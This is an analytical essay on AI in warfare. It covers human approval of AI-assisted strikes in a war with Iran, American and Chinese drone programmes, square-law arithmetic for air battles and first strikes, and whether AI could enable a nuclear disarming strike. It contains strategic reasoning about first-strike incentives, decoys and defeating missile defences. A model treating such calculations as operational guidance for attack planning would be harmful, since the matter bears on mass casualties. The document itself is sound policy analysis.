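In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, defended the use of AI, writing, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Global Security Review describes a procedure that puts a human in the loop for every strike. Analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the target, and under Army doctrine a commander gives the final approval and decides how much risk is acceptable.

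Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, gave Task & Purpose a more practical defence. He said his command collected much more information than its analysts could process and left a lot of it "on the floor". Ignoring intelligence can also kill civilians, so returning to slower methods would not necessarily be safer. For example, a better-connected system might have shown planners the analyst's 2019 note.

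On 16 September, witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions testified at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's congressional hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, they warned that human approval may not ensure human control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene as it takes on more of the work of finding and recommending targets. They were concerned about decision-support systems as well as weapons that select their own targets.

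The Minab strike supports the critics on the main point. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision to strike the school. He is probably right, but that person's approval did nothing to protect the children if the only information available was a record that called the building a military site. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the person needed a realistic chance of deciding differently.

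More time alone would not have supplied the missing note, though it might have allowed somebody to check a recent satellite image or an online map. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening attack had cut the time for such checks. But the record had been wrong for about a decade, and the military could have corrected it during those years without slowing the attack. The neglect of the database was therefore at least as serious as the hurry in February. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) made a similar argument in March, treating the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

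### The opening attack as a first strike

A conventional first strike succeeds to the extent that it leaves the enemy unable to hit back or keep fighting, so the number of targets struck is an incomplete measure of success. The White House total for the 38 days includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, but it does not show what share of Iran's missiles, launchers and drones the attack destroyed, or how many of the targets struck still worked afterwards.

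Enough of Iran's forces survived for it to retaliate almost at once. On the second day of the war, Iran launched the attack during which Kuwait mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. Le Poidevin (2026) reported that by 4 March the UN mission was condemning both Iran's strikes across the region and the American and Israeli attacks that had provoked them. American forces struck some 12,000 more targets over the next five weeks. Some of those strikes may have been planned from the start, but the United States would hardly have needed so many if the first day's attacks had disarmed Iran.

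One source told The Washington Post that Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations" and so reduced Iran's ability to counterstrike, according to Hvylya. This is plausible, since faster strikes can destroy launchers before they fire. But nobody outside the two governments can test the claim without knowing what Iran would have launched against a slower attack.

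Faster targeting can reduce the number of surviving launchers only up to a limit. Suppose a defender has 500 mobile launchers. The attacker locates 60% of them, reaches half of those before they move, and destroys 80% of the ones it reaches. It destroys 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24%, of the launchers, and 380 survive. If faster targeting lets the attacker reach 90% of the located launchers in time, it destroys 43% and 284 survive. Even with instant targeting, 260 would survive, because the attacker never found 200 of them and its weapons failed against another 60. To do better, it would need sensors that find more launchers or weapons that destroy more of the ones they reach.

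A military can also destroy enemy forces without winning the war. The Nation (2026) compares the enthusiasm for AI targeting with the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam, where sensors were supposed to transform the fighting but the Vietcong responded with fairly simple countermeasures. It makes the same criticism of precision strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan. Those were long wars against insurgents, so they are imperfect guides to an air campaign against a state, but they show that an army can hit most of its targets and still not achieve its political goal. Davis made a similar point with his charts of nuclear targets.

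Other governments may draw the opposite lesson from the opening day, especially if they pay more attention to the 1,000 targets than to the retaliation. A state that expects such an attack will lower its estimate of how it would fare if struck first (S). Suppose that it values striking first at 0.5 and that S falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Its strike threshold then drops from 83% to 62.5%, even though it has bought no new weapons. It could raise the threshold again by hiding or dispersing its launchers, which would make them harder for Maven to find.

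Decision-support software can also mislead its users about what a rival is doing. In September, Torpey described a case in which an American special operations analyst used a chatbot that wrongly reported nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran. The American military nearly boarded the ship. Such an error raises a leader's estimate of the threat without changing F or S. Boarding the ship would also have given China a reason to raise its own estimate.

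## Crewed fighters, drone wingmen and converted jets around Taiwan

Around Taiwan, American aircraft would face a Chinese air force of similar strength, which can fly from bases just across the strait. They faced no such opponent when they attacked Iran. Both countries are adding uncrewed aircraft to their crewed fighters. The United States is buying new drones to accompany its pilots, while China is developing advanced drones and has converted retired J-6 fighters to fly without a pilot. Neither country has fought an air battle with such a mixed force, so planners have to estimate the outcome from tests, published research and simple mathematical models.

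### What a drone wingman does alone

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an American drone designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. The US Air Force is buying two types, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. Both can fire the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that crewed American fighters have carried since the 1990s. A pilot could send the drone ahead to shoot from a position too dangerous for a person.

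The pilot gives the drone a task, and software flies it. In November 2026 Hivemind, a program from the company Shield AI, flew several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range, as Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

Only a human operator may decide to release a weapon from a CCA, which "will not autonomously employ weapons", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. But the drone can carry out the firing sequence by itself "within pilot-defined parameters", and a human supervises its flying rather than controlling it directly.

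The Air Force has not explained the parameters. They might let the pilot approve only one missile against one aircraft, which would leave the drone little freedom, or approve attacks on any hostile aircraft in a given area, which would be closer to an Aegis captain's rules for automatic fire. The promise that a person decides each release suggests the narrower reading. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, declined to give more details of the first missile test, citing operational security. The Air Force could also change the rule in wartime.

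The person in charge of a drone need not be in the nearest fighter. When Australia's similar MQ-28 Ghost Bat fired its first AIM-120, it was flying with Super Hornet fighters, but an E-7 radar aircraft was in charge of it, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera*. The E-7 handed over the target before the drone received authority to fire. Such handovers could keep a drone useful after an enemy shoots down the fighter directing it. They also add radio links that an enemy can jam and more points where systems may fail to work together, as the Tornado and the Patriot battery did in 2003.

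### Tests and production in late 2026

The CCA has fired missiles, but not at real aircraft. In July a Fury fired an inert AIM-120 at a simulated target, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). In November a Vengeance fired one from its internal weapons bay at a digital target, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). These tests show that the drones can take an order and release a missile safely, but they provide little evidence of how the drones would do against a pilot who turns, jams their radar and shoots back.

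Work with crewed fighters is also at an early stage. The Air Force took delivery of an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in September, according to *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* (Singsit, 2026). The type was already flying with crewed fighters by then, but *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) described real teaming trials as still to come.

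Two drones of each type flew from Creech to Florida at the start of December for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations for the unit preparing CCAs for service, had said in September that the Air Force had not yet tried them in a large force "for real". The exercise was to include the first live run of a complete CCA kill chain. One of Bartlett's questions was, "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" An Air Force general has also warned that controlling CCAs could overwhelm pilots with data. Apache crews had the same trouble with the much simpler Shadow drone.

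In June the Air Force gave General Atomics and Anduril production contracts for at least 150 drones in total by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. By September the goal had become at least 500 by 2032, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million for the programme and another $150 million for advance procurement, according to DefenseScoop.

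Buying two types of drone protects the Air Force if one has a faulty engine or wing, but it may not protect against faulty software. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to be the primary supplier of mission autonomy software for the first batch, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). If both types run the winner's software, one error could disable both, a common-cause failure.

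The first operational CCAs are due late this decade, so a Chinese planner assessing an American attack in December 2026 should count none. For 2032, the planner could start with an estimate of 500, but the barriers that delayed Replicator are a reason to expect fewer.

### China's three-part modernisation

In 2020 Xi Jinping, China's leader, summed up the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". The RAND study *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) explains the three terms. Mechanisation means acquiring modern weapons that match those of other major militaries in quantity and quality. Informatisation means digitising the data from those weapons and connecting them. Intelligentisation means using AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up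 decisions.

Each step builds on the previous one, but the PLA is working on all three at once. It wants to be a world-class force by the middle of the century and is experimenting with AI before it has replaced all its old weapons. The result is a mixed force in which some equipment cannot use the newest software. For example, two authors from an air defence brigade propose a system that issues live target lists, compares the available weapons and assigns one to each target, much as a delivery app assigns orders. Such a system could redirect a modern aircraft in flight, but not an old one without a data link.

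### Converted J-6 fighters and newer drones

The J-6 is China's version of the MiG-19, a Soviet fighter from the 1950s. The Chinese air force retired it from front-line service by 2010 and has since turned some airframes into drones. It displayed one at the Changchun air show in September 2025. The conversion removes the guns and the ejection seat and adds automatic flight controls. Satellite images have shown J-6s at airfields in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan. Outside estimates of the converted fleet run to 200 or more, but how many could fly is unknown.

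A converted J-6 can be useful without AI because an autopilot can fly it along a stored route to a fixed target such as a runway, which makes it more like a large cruise missile than a robotic fighter. It would appear on radar as a fast jet. At 900 km an hour it would cross a 180 km strait in 12 minutes, and Taiwan's air defence crews would have to decide whether it was a drone, a crewed fighter or a decoy. If they fired two interceptors at each of 200 J-6s, they would use 400 interceptors before the modern aircraft arrived.

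The J-6s are most useful in an opening attack, while the defender still has interceptors for them to use up. They are easy targets on their airfields, although losing them there would cost China little money. They therefore raise China's payoff from striking first (F) more than its payoff from being struck first (S), which lowers its strike threshold. A retired fighter with an autopilot can affect a crisis this way without any progress in intelligentisation.

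China's newer drones are closer to the American idea. Footage shows the GJ-11, a stealthy uncrewed aircraft, working with the J-20, a crewed stealth fighter. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested software that let one operator control more than 200 drones. Wang and colleagues say the drones could fly in formation and divide up tasks such as watching several targets. Neither the footage nor the reported test establishes what the drones could do against jamming or an armed opponent. Aircraft can fly in close formation simply by following a plan they received before take-off.

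### What Chinese military articles reveal

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from Chinese news media and 16 academic journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025. Much of the research concerns the kill chain, including how to recognise small targets, follow ships, plan missile routes and assign drones in a swarm to separate targets. A 2022 article by four researchers at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University covers how to predict the intent of uncrewed aircraft, including how to tell an attack drone from a decoy, which an opponent facing converted J-6s would also need to do.

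Chinese researchers openly acknowledge several weaknesses, including a lack of real-world data for training AI, particularly for complex air combat and underwater operations. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no recent air battles to learn from. The researchers propose using more exercises, synthetic data and algorithms that can learn from small samples. Synthetic data can supply many more examples, but a simulated American pilot will behave only as its programmers expect.

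The researchers also worry about whether commanders will know what to ask an AI system and when to doubt its answer. The PLA already has a list of "five incapables", things its officers struggle to do, such as judging a situation or making operational decisions independently. Software could help a weak officer choose a plan, but it could also hide the weakness until an enemy feeds the system false signals, maps or videos. Chinese authors describe this danger themselves, and they expect AI to change the fog of war but not remove it.

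Wang and colleagues found little discussion of other dangers, such as escalation or AI that escapes human control. They cannot tell whether PLA researchers lack interest in these subjects, discuss them in classified journals, or leave them to civilian experts. One article did warn that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military action by a "hegemonic country", apparently the United States. A planner who shares this view would consider an American first strike more likely.

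The articles may differ a great deal from what Chinese units do. Academic researchers write partly to publish, and the news media have reasons to leave out failures. The RAND team could read only the abstracts of some articles, and it had no good way to tell an influential article from one that the armed forces would never use. It found reports of real use in logistics in several regions. But it found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of faster decisions and cooperation among several drones, with no published results.

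Published research can also lag behind practice. The January 2026 report on 200 drones appeared after the review period, and the RAND study does not mention the converted J-6. An analyst who relied on journals would therefore probably overestimate how well Chinese drones cooperate and might miss the old jets in Fujian. The US Army's published praise for the Shadow was similarly misleading.

### Lanchester's square law

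Planners who do not know how two air forces would fight can still ask how many good aircraft it takes to beat a larger number of worse ones. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed a way to calculate this during the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers of aircraft on the two sides. Let a be the rate at which one of A's aircraft destroys B's aircraft, and b the rate at which one of B's destroys A's. If every aircraft can shoot at any enemy aircraft, each side loses aircraft at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting:

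dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

dA/dB = bB / aA, so aA dA = bB dB.

Integrating both sides of the equation shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, B reaches zero first and A wins. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. If A wins, it has √(A² − (b/a)B²) aircraft left, where A and B are the starting numbers.

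With long-range weapons, a whole force can shoot at once. A larger force then fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more aircraft, so doubling its size makes it four times as powerful. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, contrasts this with earlier forms of combat, in which doubling a force only doubled its power. In one-on-one fighting, the extra soldiers had to wait their turn.

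### RAND on quantity and quality

In another RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) used the square law to examine whether AI favours larger forces. As a historical example, they compared the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, with the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. The jet was roughly nine times as lethal, but three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to match it, since 3² = 9. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the team thinks a 9-to-1 lethality advantage is probably about the largest any side can have against a capable opponent.

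AI matters here because it could make the extra aircraft cheap. RAND estimates that a J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so a country could buy 470 drones for the price of 100 J-20s. Under the square law, each J-20 would have to be 22 times as effective as a drone for the two forces to be evenly matched, which is far beyond the Me 262's advantage. If each J-20 were nine times as effective, 300 drones would match 100 J-20s for about 64% of the price. Drones also have no pilots to train, and an air force could store them for years like missiles.

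In another RAND example, 950 cheap aircraft beat 300 that are each nine times as effective. ScienceBlog writes that the larger force wins "every time", but the margin is small. The strengths are 902,500 and 810,000, so the better aircraft would win if each were just over ten times as effective, or if they destroyed 51 of the 950 on the ground before the battle.

The law does not determine which country should have the larger force. RAND's example matches an American type of drone against a Chinese fighter, but Wang and colleagues point out that China is a world leader in making cheap drones. If numbers become more important, Chinese factories could benefit more than American ones.

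### How a first strike changes the battle

If one side has 100 aircraft, each nine times as effective as one of the enemy's 300, the two sides are equally strong, because 9 × 100² and 300² are both 90,000. Neither side should then expect to win.

The smaller side then attacks first and destroys 90 of the 300 on the ground. The enemy loses 30% of its aircraft but 51% of its strength, which falls to 210², or 44,100. The smaller side wins with √(100² − 210²/9), or about 71 aircraft left. If the smaller side's aircraft are actually only four times as effective, its strength is 40,000 and it loses despite the successful surprise attack. The enemy keeps √(210² − 4 × 100²), or about 64 aircraft.

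| Effectiveness of the smaller side's aircraft | Nobody strikes first (100 against 300) | Smaller side destroys 90 first (100 against 210) | Larger side destroys 30 first (70 against 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | Draw | Smaller side wins with 71 | Larger side wins with 214 |
| 4.5 times | Larger side wins with 212 | Smaller side wins with 14 | Larger side wins with 261 |
| 4 times | Larger side wins with 224 | Larger side wins with 64 | Larger side wins with 265 |

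With a quality advantage of nine, the smaller side wins if it strikes first and loses everything if the enemy does. If it values victory at 0.8 and any defeat at 0.2, its strike threshold is 25%. With an advantage of four, it loses either way, so striking first would gain it nothing even if it were certain of being attacked. Only the estimate of quality differs between the two cases, since the number of aircraft and the success of the surprise attack are the same. The critical value is 4.41, the ratio of 210² to 100².

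### What the model leaves out

In Lanchester's model, aircraft never run out of missiles. Suppose instead that each of the 100 better aircraft carries four and that half of them hit. Even if all 100 survive long enough to fire everything, they can destroy only 200 enemy aircraft before they have to land, so at least ten of the 210 would still be flying. A better radar would not help once the missiles were gone. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes developed salvo equations that treat combat as an exchange of missile volleys and subtract intercepted missiles before calculating each side's losses. These equations suit a war over Taiwan better than Lanchester's model of continuous fire, but they require additional figures that planners do not have.

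The model also assumes that every surviving aircraft is always in the air. Real aircraft return to base to refuel, and an enemy can bomb them there. If the better aircraft could spend only half as much time over the strait as the enemy's, their advantage of nine would fall to 4.5, and they would win with 14 aircraft left instead of 71. American pilots countered the Me 262's quality by attacking it during takeoff and landing, when it was slow.

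Bases are a particular problem for CCAs because neither current type can refuel in the air. The trip from Creech to Florida was roughly 1,785 miles, according to Trevithick and Altman. That is about the distance to Taiwan from Guam, a major American base in the Pacific. Even if the drones flew it nonstop, that would not show that they could fly from Guam to Taiwan, fight and return. Closer bases would let them fly more often but would be easier for Chinese missiles to reach. CSBA's *No Dominant Strategy* compares 15 ways of spreading CCAs across bases during a Chinese invasion in the 2030s. In August the Air Force tested portable control stations that could direct the drones from rough sites, according to Air Force Materiel Command.

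Decoys can have as large an effect as distance. Suppose that 210 converted J-6s join the 210 surviving fighters and that the better side cannot tell them apart. Half of its shots then hit J-6s instead of fighters, its effective advantage falls to 4.5, and it again finishes with 14 aircraft. Nine more J-6s would make it lose, so an analyst who ignored them would predict the wrong winner. Counting them as fighters would also be a mistake, because it would exaggerate their ability to shoot down aircraft.

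A single figure for effectiveness also obscures the differences within each force. A force might have 50 crewed fighters with an advantage of 14 and 50 drones with an advantage of 4. The average is 9, but if an enemy destroys the fighters first, the remaining force has an advantage of only 4. If the drones also needed those pilots' permission to shoot, the loss of one fighter could stop several armed drones from firing until another pilot or a ground station took over.

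### Hiding, finding and deception

The RAND study describes decoys as part of a wider contest between hiding and finding. Faster software should help the searching side combine satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals. The RAND team expects the hiding side to use AI too, in what it calls "fog of war machines". According to ScienceBlog, these would coordinate physical and electronic decoys, move forces when no satellite was overhead, generate false radio traffic and sometimes reveal a real unit to add to the confusion.

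The team gives a mathematical reason why the finder may not win. Combining many sensor reports into one picture is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and a planner usually needs only a good approximation. Missing information is the more practical difficulty, since no computer can identify an aircraft that none of its sensors has detected.

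Hiding aircraft well can make a first strike less attractive. If the smaller side in the example finds only 60 of the 90 aircraft it hoped to destroy, it faces 240 and needs an advantage of 5.76 instead of 4.41 to draw. But deception can also create alarm, because a government that launches decoys, moves its aircraft and fills the air with false radio traffic to protect itself may look as if it is about to attack. The rival might then think an attack more likely just as it became less confident that its own first strike would work.

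### Why effectiveness is the weakest figure

Errors in estimating effectiveness are likely to matter more than errors in counting aircraft, even though the model squares numbers but not effectiveness, because planners can usually count aircraft fairly well. If a satellite analyst reports 210 fighters when there are 231, the true number is 10% higher than reported and the true strength is 21% higher. An estimate of effectiveness could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would double or halve the calculated strength.

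The evidence is thin even for older weapons. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, has emphasized what analysts call the "base of sand" problem: combat models are based on very little knowledge of how real battles work. The CCA and the GJ-11 also lack the kind of record that crewed fighters have from wars and decades of exercises.

Effectiveness can also change while the aircraft stay the same. A software update could fix the way a drone shares targets or introduce a fault into every drone that receives it. Jamming could cut drones off from the people who must approve their shots. A force that was nine times as effective in an exercise might be four times as effective on the first day of a war, and its commanders might learn this only after attacking.

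The two sides may also use different figures. If American planners privately put their advantage at four, they would expect to lose even after a successful surprise attack. Chinese planners, impressed by the missile tests, might put it at nine. They would then expect the United States to win after the same attack, and might prepare for one that nobody intended. The Air Force plans to release only limited details of Emerald Flag. Publishing poor results might correct the Chinese estimate, but it would also show China that it had a better chance in a war than it had thought.

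## Nuclear forces with old command systems and new sensors

Nuclear forces are also mixed forces. Governments automated parts of their nuclear command systems from the 1960s onwards and are now considering where to add AI. Meanwhile, new sensors and software might help a rival find their weapons. A planner who overestimated a fighter's effectiveness might lose an air battle over Taiwan, but one who even slightly overestimated the chance of destroying each enemy nuclear missile could lose cities, because a few surviving warheads are enough for retaliation.

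### What machines already do

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the American network has more than 150 systems. They include satellites that sense the heat of a missile launch, ground radars, detectors for nuclear explosions, and fixed and mobile command centres.

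Automation is oldest at the two ends of this network. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that software at the beginning detects and tracks possible missiles, and people interpret its output. At the other end, machines transmit the launch order. During the Cold War, the American Emergency Action Message system delivered the order automatically to commanders in the field once a person activated it.

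The Soviet Union also automated part of the step in between. Its Perimeter system, nicknamed Dead Hand, was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once somebody had switched Perimeter on, it used radiation, earthquake and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked whether its link to the leaders still worked. If not, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

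Accounts differ on the details and on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, Lalwani's co-author, told 80,000 Hours that it triggered retaliation automatically. In most accounts, though, the system controlled who had the authority to launch, and a person still decided whether to use it. Britain prepares for the same emergency by keeping a sealed letter from the prime minister on each of its nuclear submarines, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country.

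Such arrangements reduce an attacker's gain from killing the leaders. They may also make those leaders more patient, since they need not rush to retaliate while they are still alive. A state could also use automation to threaten others. Schwartz and Horowitz gave British members of Parliament and members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to help. In all three surveys, they found some evidence that a nuclear threat was more credible or effective if a machine would carry it out. The results were inconsistent, and answering a survey is very different from facing a real threat, but the surveys suggest a reason to automate other than speed.

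### The false alarm of 1983

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, falsely indicated that an American nuclear attack was on its way. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that Petrov chose not to alert them. In both accounts, he did not report an attack.

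Petrov also judged whether an attack was plausible. As with Patriot's missile icons, an alarm is more credible when attacks are more likely. Suppose an officer puts the chance of an attack on an ordinary night at 1 in 10,000, and the warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one night in 100. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is about 1%. In a crisis, the officer might put the chance of attack at 1 in 20 before any alarm. The same alarm would then be 84% likely to be real.

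People have also caught false alarms during a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had begun. An officer recognised the mistake before the base launched its nuclear-armed interceptors. Scott Sagan tells the story in *The Limits of Safety*, which the *Introduction* to a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review summarises. These two cases show that human judgement can work, but not how reliably, because a bad enough failure might have left no record to study.

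A more accurate computer could make an officer in Petrov's position less likely to doubt it. In experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

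### New software and the promise of human control

The United States is modernising its nuclear command, control and communications systems, but Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to other military uses. They mention cybersecurity for command networks as one area of progress. Early warning is another possible use. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile. Agahi adds that AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect a faulty sensor.

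This kind of software can learn from real missile tests, but there is no data on nuclear attacks against a nuclear power. A real attacker would probably jam sensors, hack networks and launch decoys at the same time. Developers would have to simulate those conditions, so the software would be least proven for an actual nuclear attack, when it matters most.

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) was seeking software to combine radar, satellite and intelligence data on space and missile threats. In its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* call, DIU asks for new data to reach the screen within five seconds, and ideally two, and for alerts that can support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". The call does not mention nuclear launch decisions, but early-warning crews could adopt such a tool.

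In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" seems to make the promise cover warning as well as launch. Britain, France and China have also said that people must control nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that the principle has no agreed definitions. An analyst who examines the radar data and one who approves a computer's summary could both count as a human in the loop, but only the first could easily discover that the summary was wrong.

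### The 2026 case for a disarming strike

Better warning would matter less if an attacker could destroy the defender's weapons before the defender used them. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to do this by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to meet six requirements at once.

| Requirement | How AI-assisted research might help |
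|---|---|
| Prevent a launch on warning | Missiles fired from nearby submarines; cyberattacks that delay or confuse the warning |
| Destroy submarines | Radar and laser satellites to find them; underwater drones to follow them |
| Destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy missile silos | Faster and more accurate missiles |
| Intercept surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |
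| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Accurate, low-yield warheads that kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions |

Pimpale thinks cost has done more than physics to prevent such a strike. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI does most of the design and engineering and the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, defending becomes cheaper than attacking.

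The argument depends on cutting costs about tenfold, and the evidence for that is incomplete. Pimpale cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48% of their money on research, 21–22% on administration, and the remaining 31–51% on making and launching rockets. If AI made all the research and administration free, the companies would still spend about a third to a half of what they do now. A tenfold cut would also require production and launch costs to fall by 68–80%. That might be possible, since some components cost far more than their materials, but automating office work alone would not achieve it.

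Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, may underestimate how quickly AI software will improve. Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s, but as of December 2026, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Satellites and interceptors still need factories, launches and tests, and Pimpale allows two to five years between gaining a sufficient AI lead and being able to strike.

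Other versions of the argument emphasise speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence could make nuclear weapons easier to find, and that autonomous weapons could destroy them and command posts very quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that nuclear forces change slowly. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and is due to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI greatly speeds up a rival's weapons research, a new submarine could face sensors that did not exist when its design began.

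### Submarines, launchers and decoys

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the case for submarine-hunting AI is weak. Radar works poorly through seawater, so navies rely mainly on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided with one another underwater. An attacker would also have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean and find every submarine at the same moment.

Satellites could get around part of this problem. Radar can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and Pimpale says lasers might find a submarine as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. But a sighting is useless once the submarine moves on. The attacker would need underwater drones to follow it, and today's drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over limited distances. The defender could also draw the drones away by playing recordings of a submarine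 through underwater loudspeakers.

Cold War history gives some support to both sides. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. A technical lead can therefore expose part of a nuclear force for years. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the Navy never tracked them well enough for a disarming strike, and the Soviet Union eventually adapted.

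Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry Russian and Chinese nuclear missiles, are easier to photograph but can move before a weapon arrives. A launcher that can drive in any direction at 40 km an hour could be anywhere within about 140 square kilometres after 10 minutes and about 1,260 after 30. Doubling its speed would quadruple both areas. The attacker would have less area to search if the launcher had to stay on roads, or if a satellite kept watching it and corrected the incoming missile's course. The defender can respond with nets over roads, tunnels and dummy trucks. Countries can build these defences far faster than submarines, so the slow pace of major nuclear programmes may matter less for mobile launchers.

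Decoys also weaken the case for cheap missile defence. Pimpale uses hypothetical prices of $100,000 for an interceptor and $1 million for a missile. At those prices, if the missile releases one warhead and nine convincing decoys, and the defence fires two interceptors at each object, stopping that missile costs $2 million, so the cost advantage returns to the side with the missiles. Current defences are also very small. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit. Firing four at each missile would give a 96% chance of stopping it, but the interceptors would run out after 11 missiles, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be 63%.

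### Launching before the missiles land

A country can also save its silo-based missiles by firing them while the attack is under way, a policy called launch on warning or launch under attack. A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale estimates that leaders would need more than 15 minutes to assess a warning and order retaliation, but a submarine near the coast could hit inland targets in under 10 minutes.

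AI can do little about that gap if people keep the final decision. Cutting a display's delay from five seconds to two saves three seconds out of 15 minutes. Software could save more if it helped people rule out a false alarm quickly. Otherwise, the defender could gain the missing minutes only by shortening human deliberation or by giving officers in the field launch authority in advance. Both would make retaliation more certain but a repeat of 1983 more dangerous.

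An attack would be easiest on an ordinary day in peacetime, because Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in known garages and most countries keep only some of their missile submarines at sea. But in Ellsberg's formula, a leader who expects no enemy attack would strike only if a successful attack were worth more than peace. In a crisis, a leader who fears an enemy attack has a motive to strike first, but by then the defender has probably moved its launchers out of their garages and sent more submarines to sea.

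### The arithmetic of near-perfect success

Suppose that a country has 100 launchers and that an attacker has the same chance, q, of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that success against one launcher says nothing about the next, the chance that none survives is q multiplied by itself 100 times:

P(no survivors) = q¹⁰⁰.

At q = 97%, this gives a 5% chance of disarming the enemy. At 99%, the chance is 37%, so the attacker would still fail nearly two times out of three.

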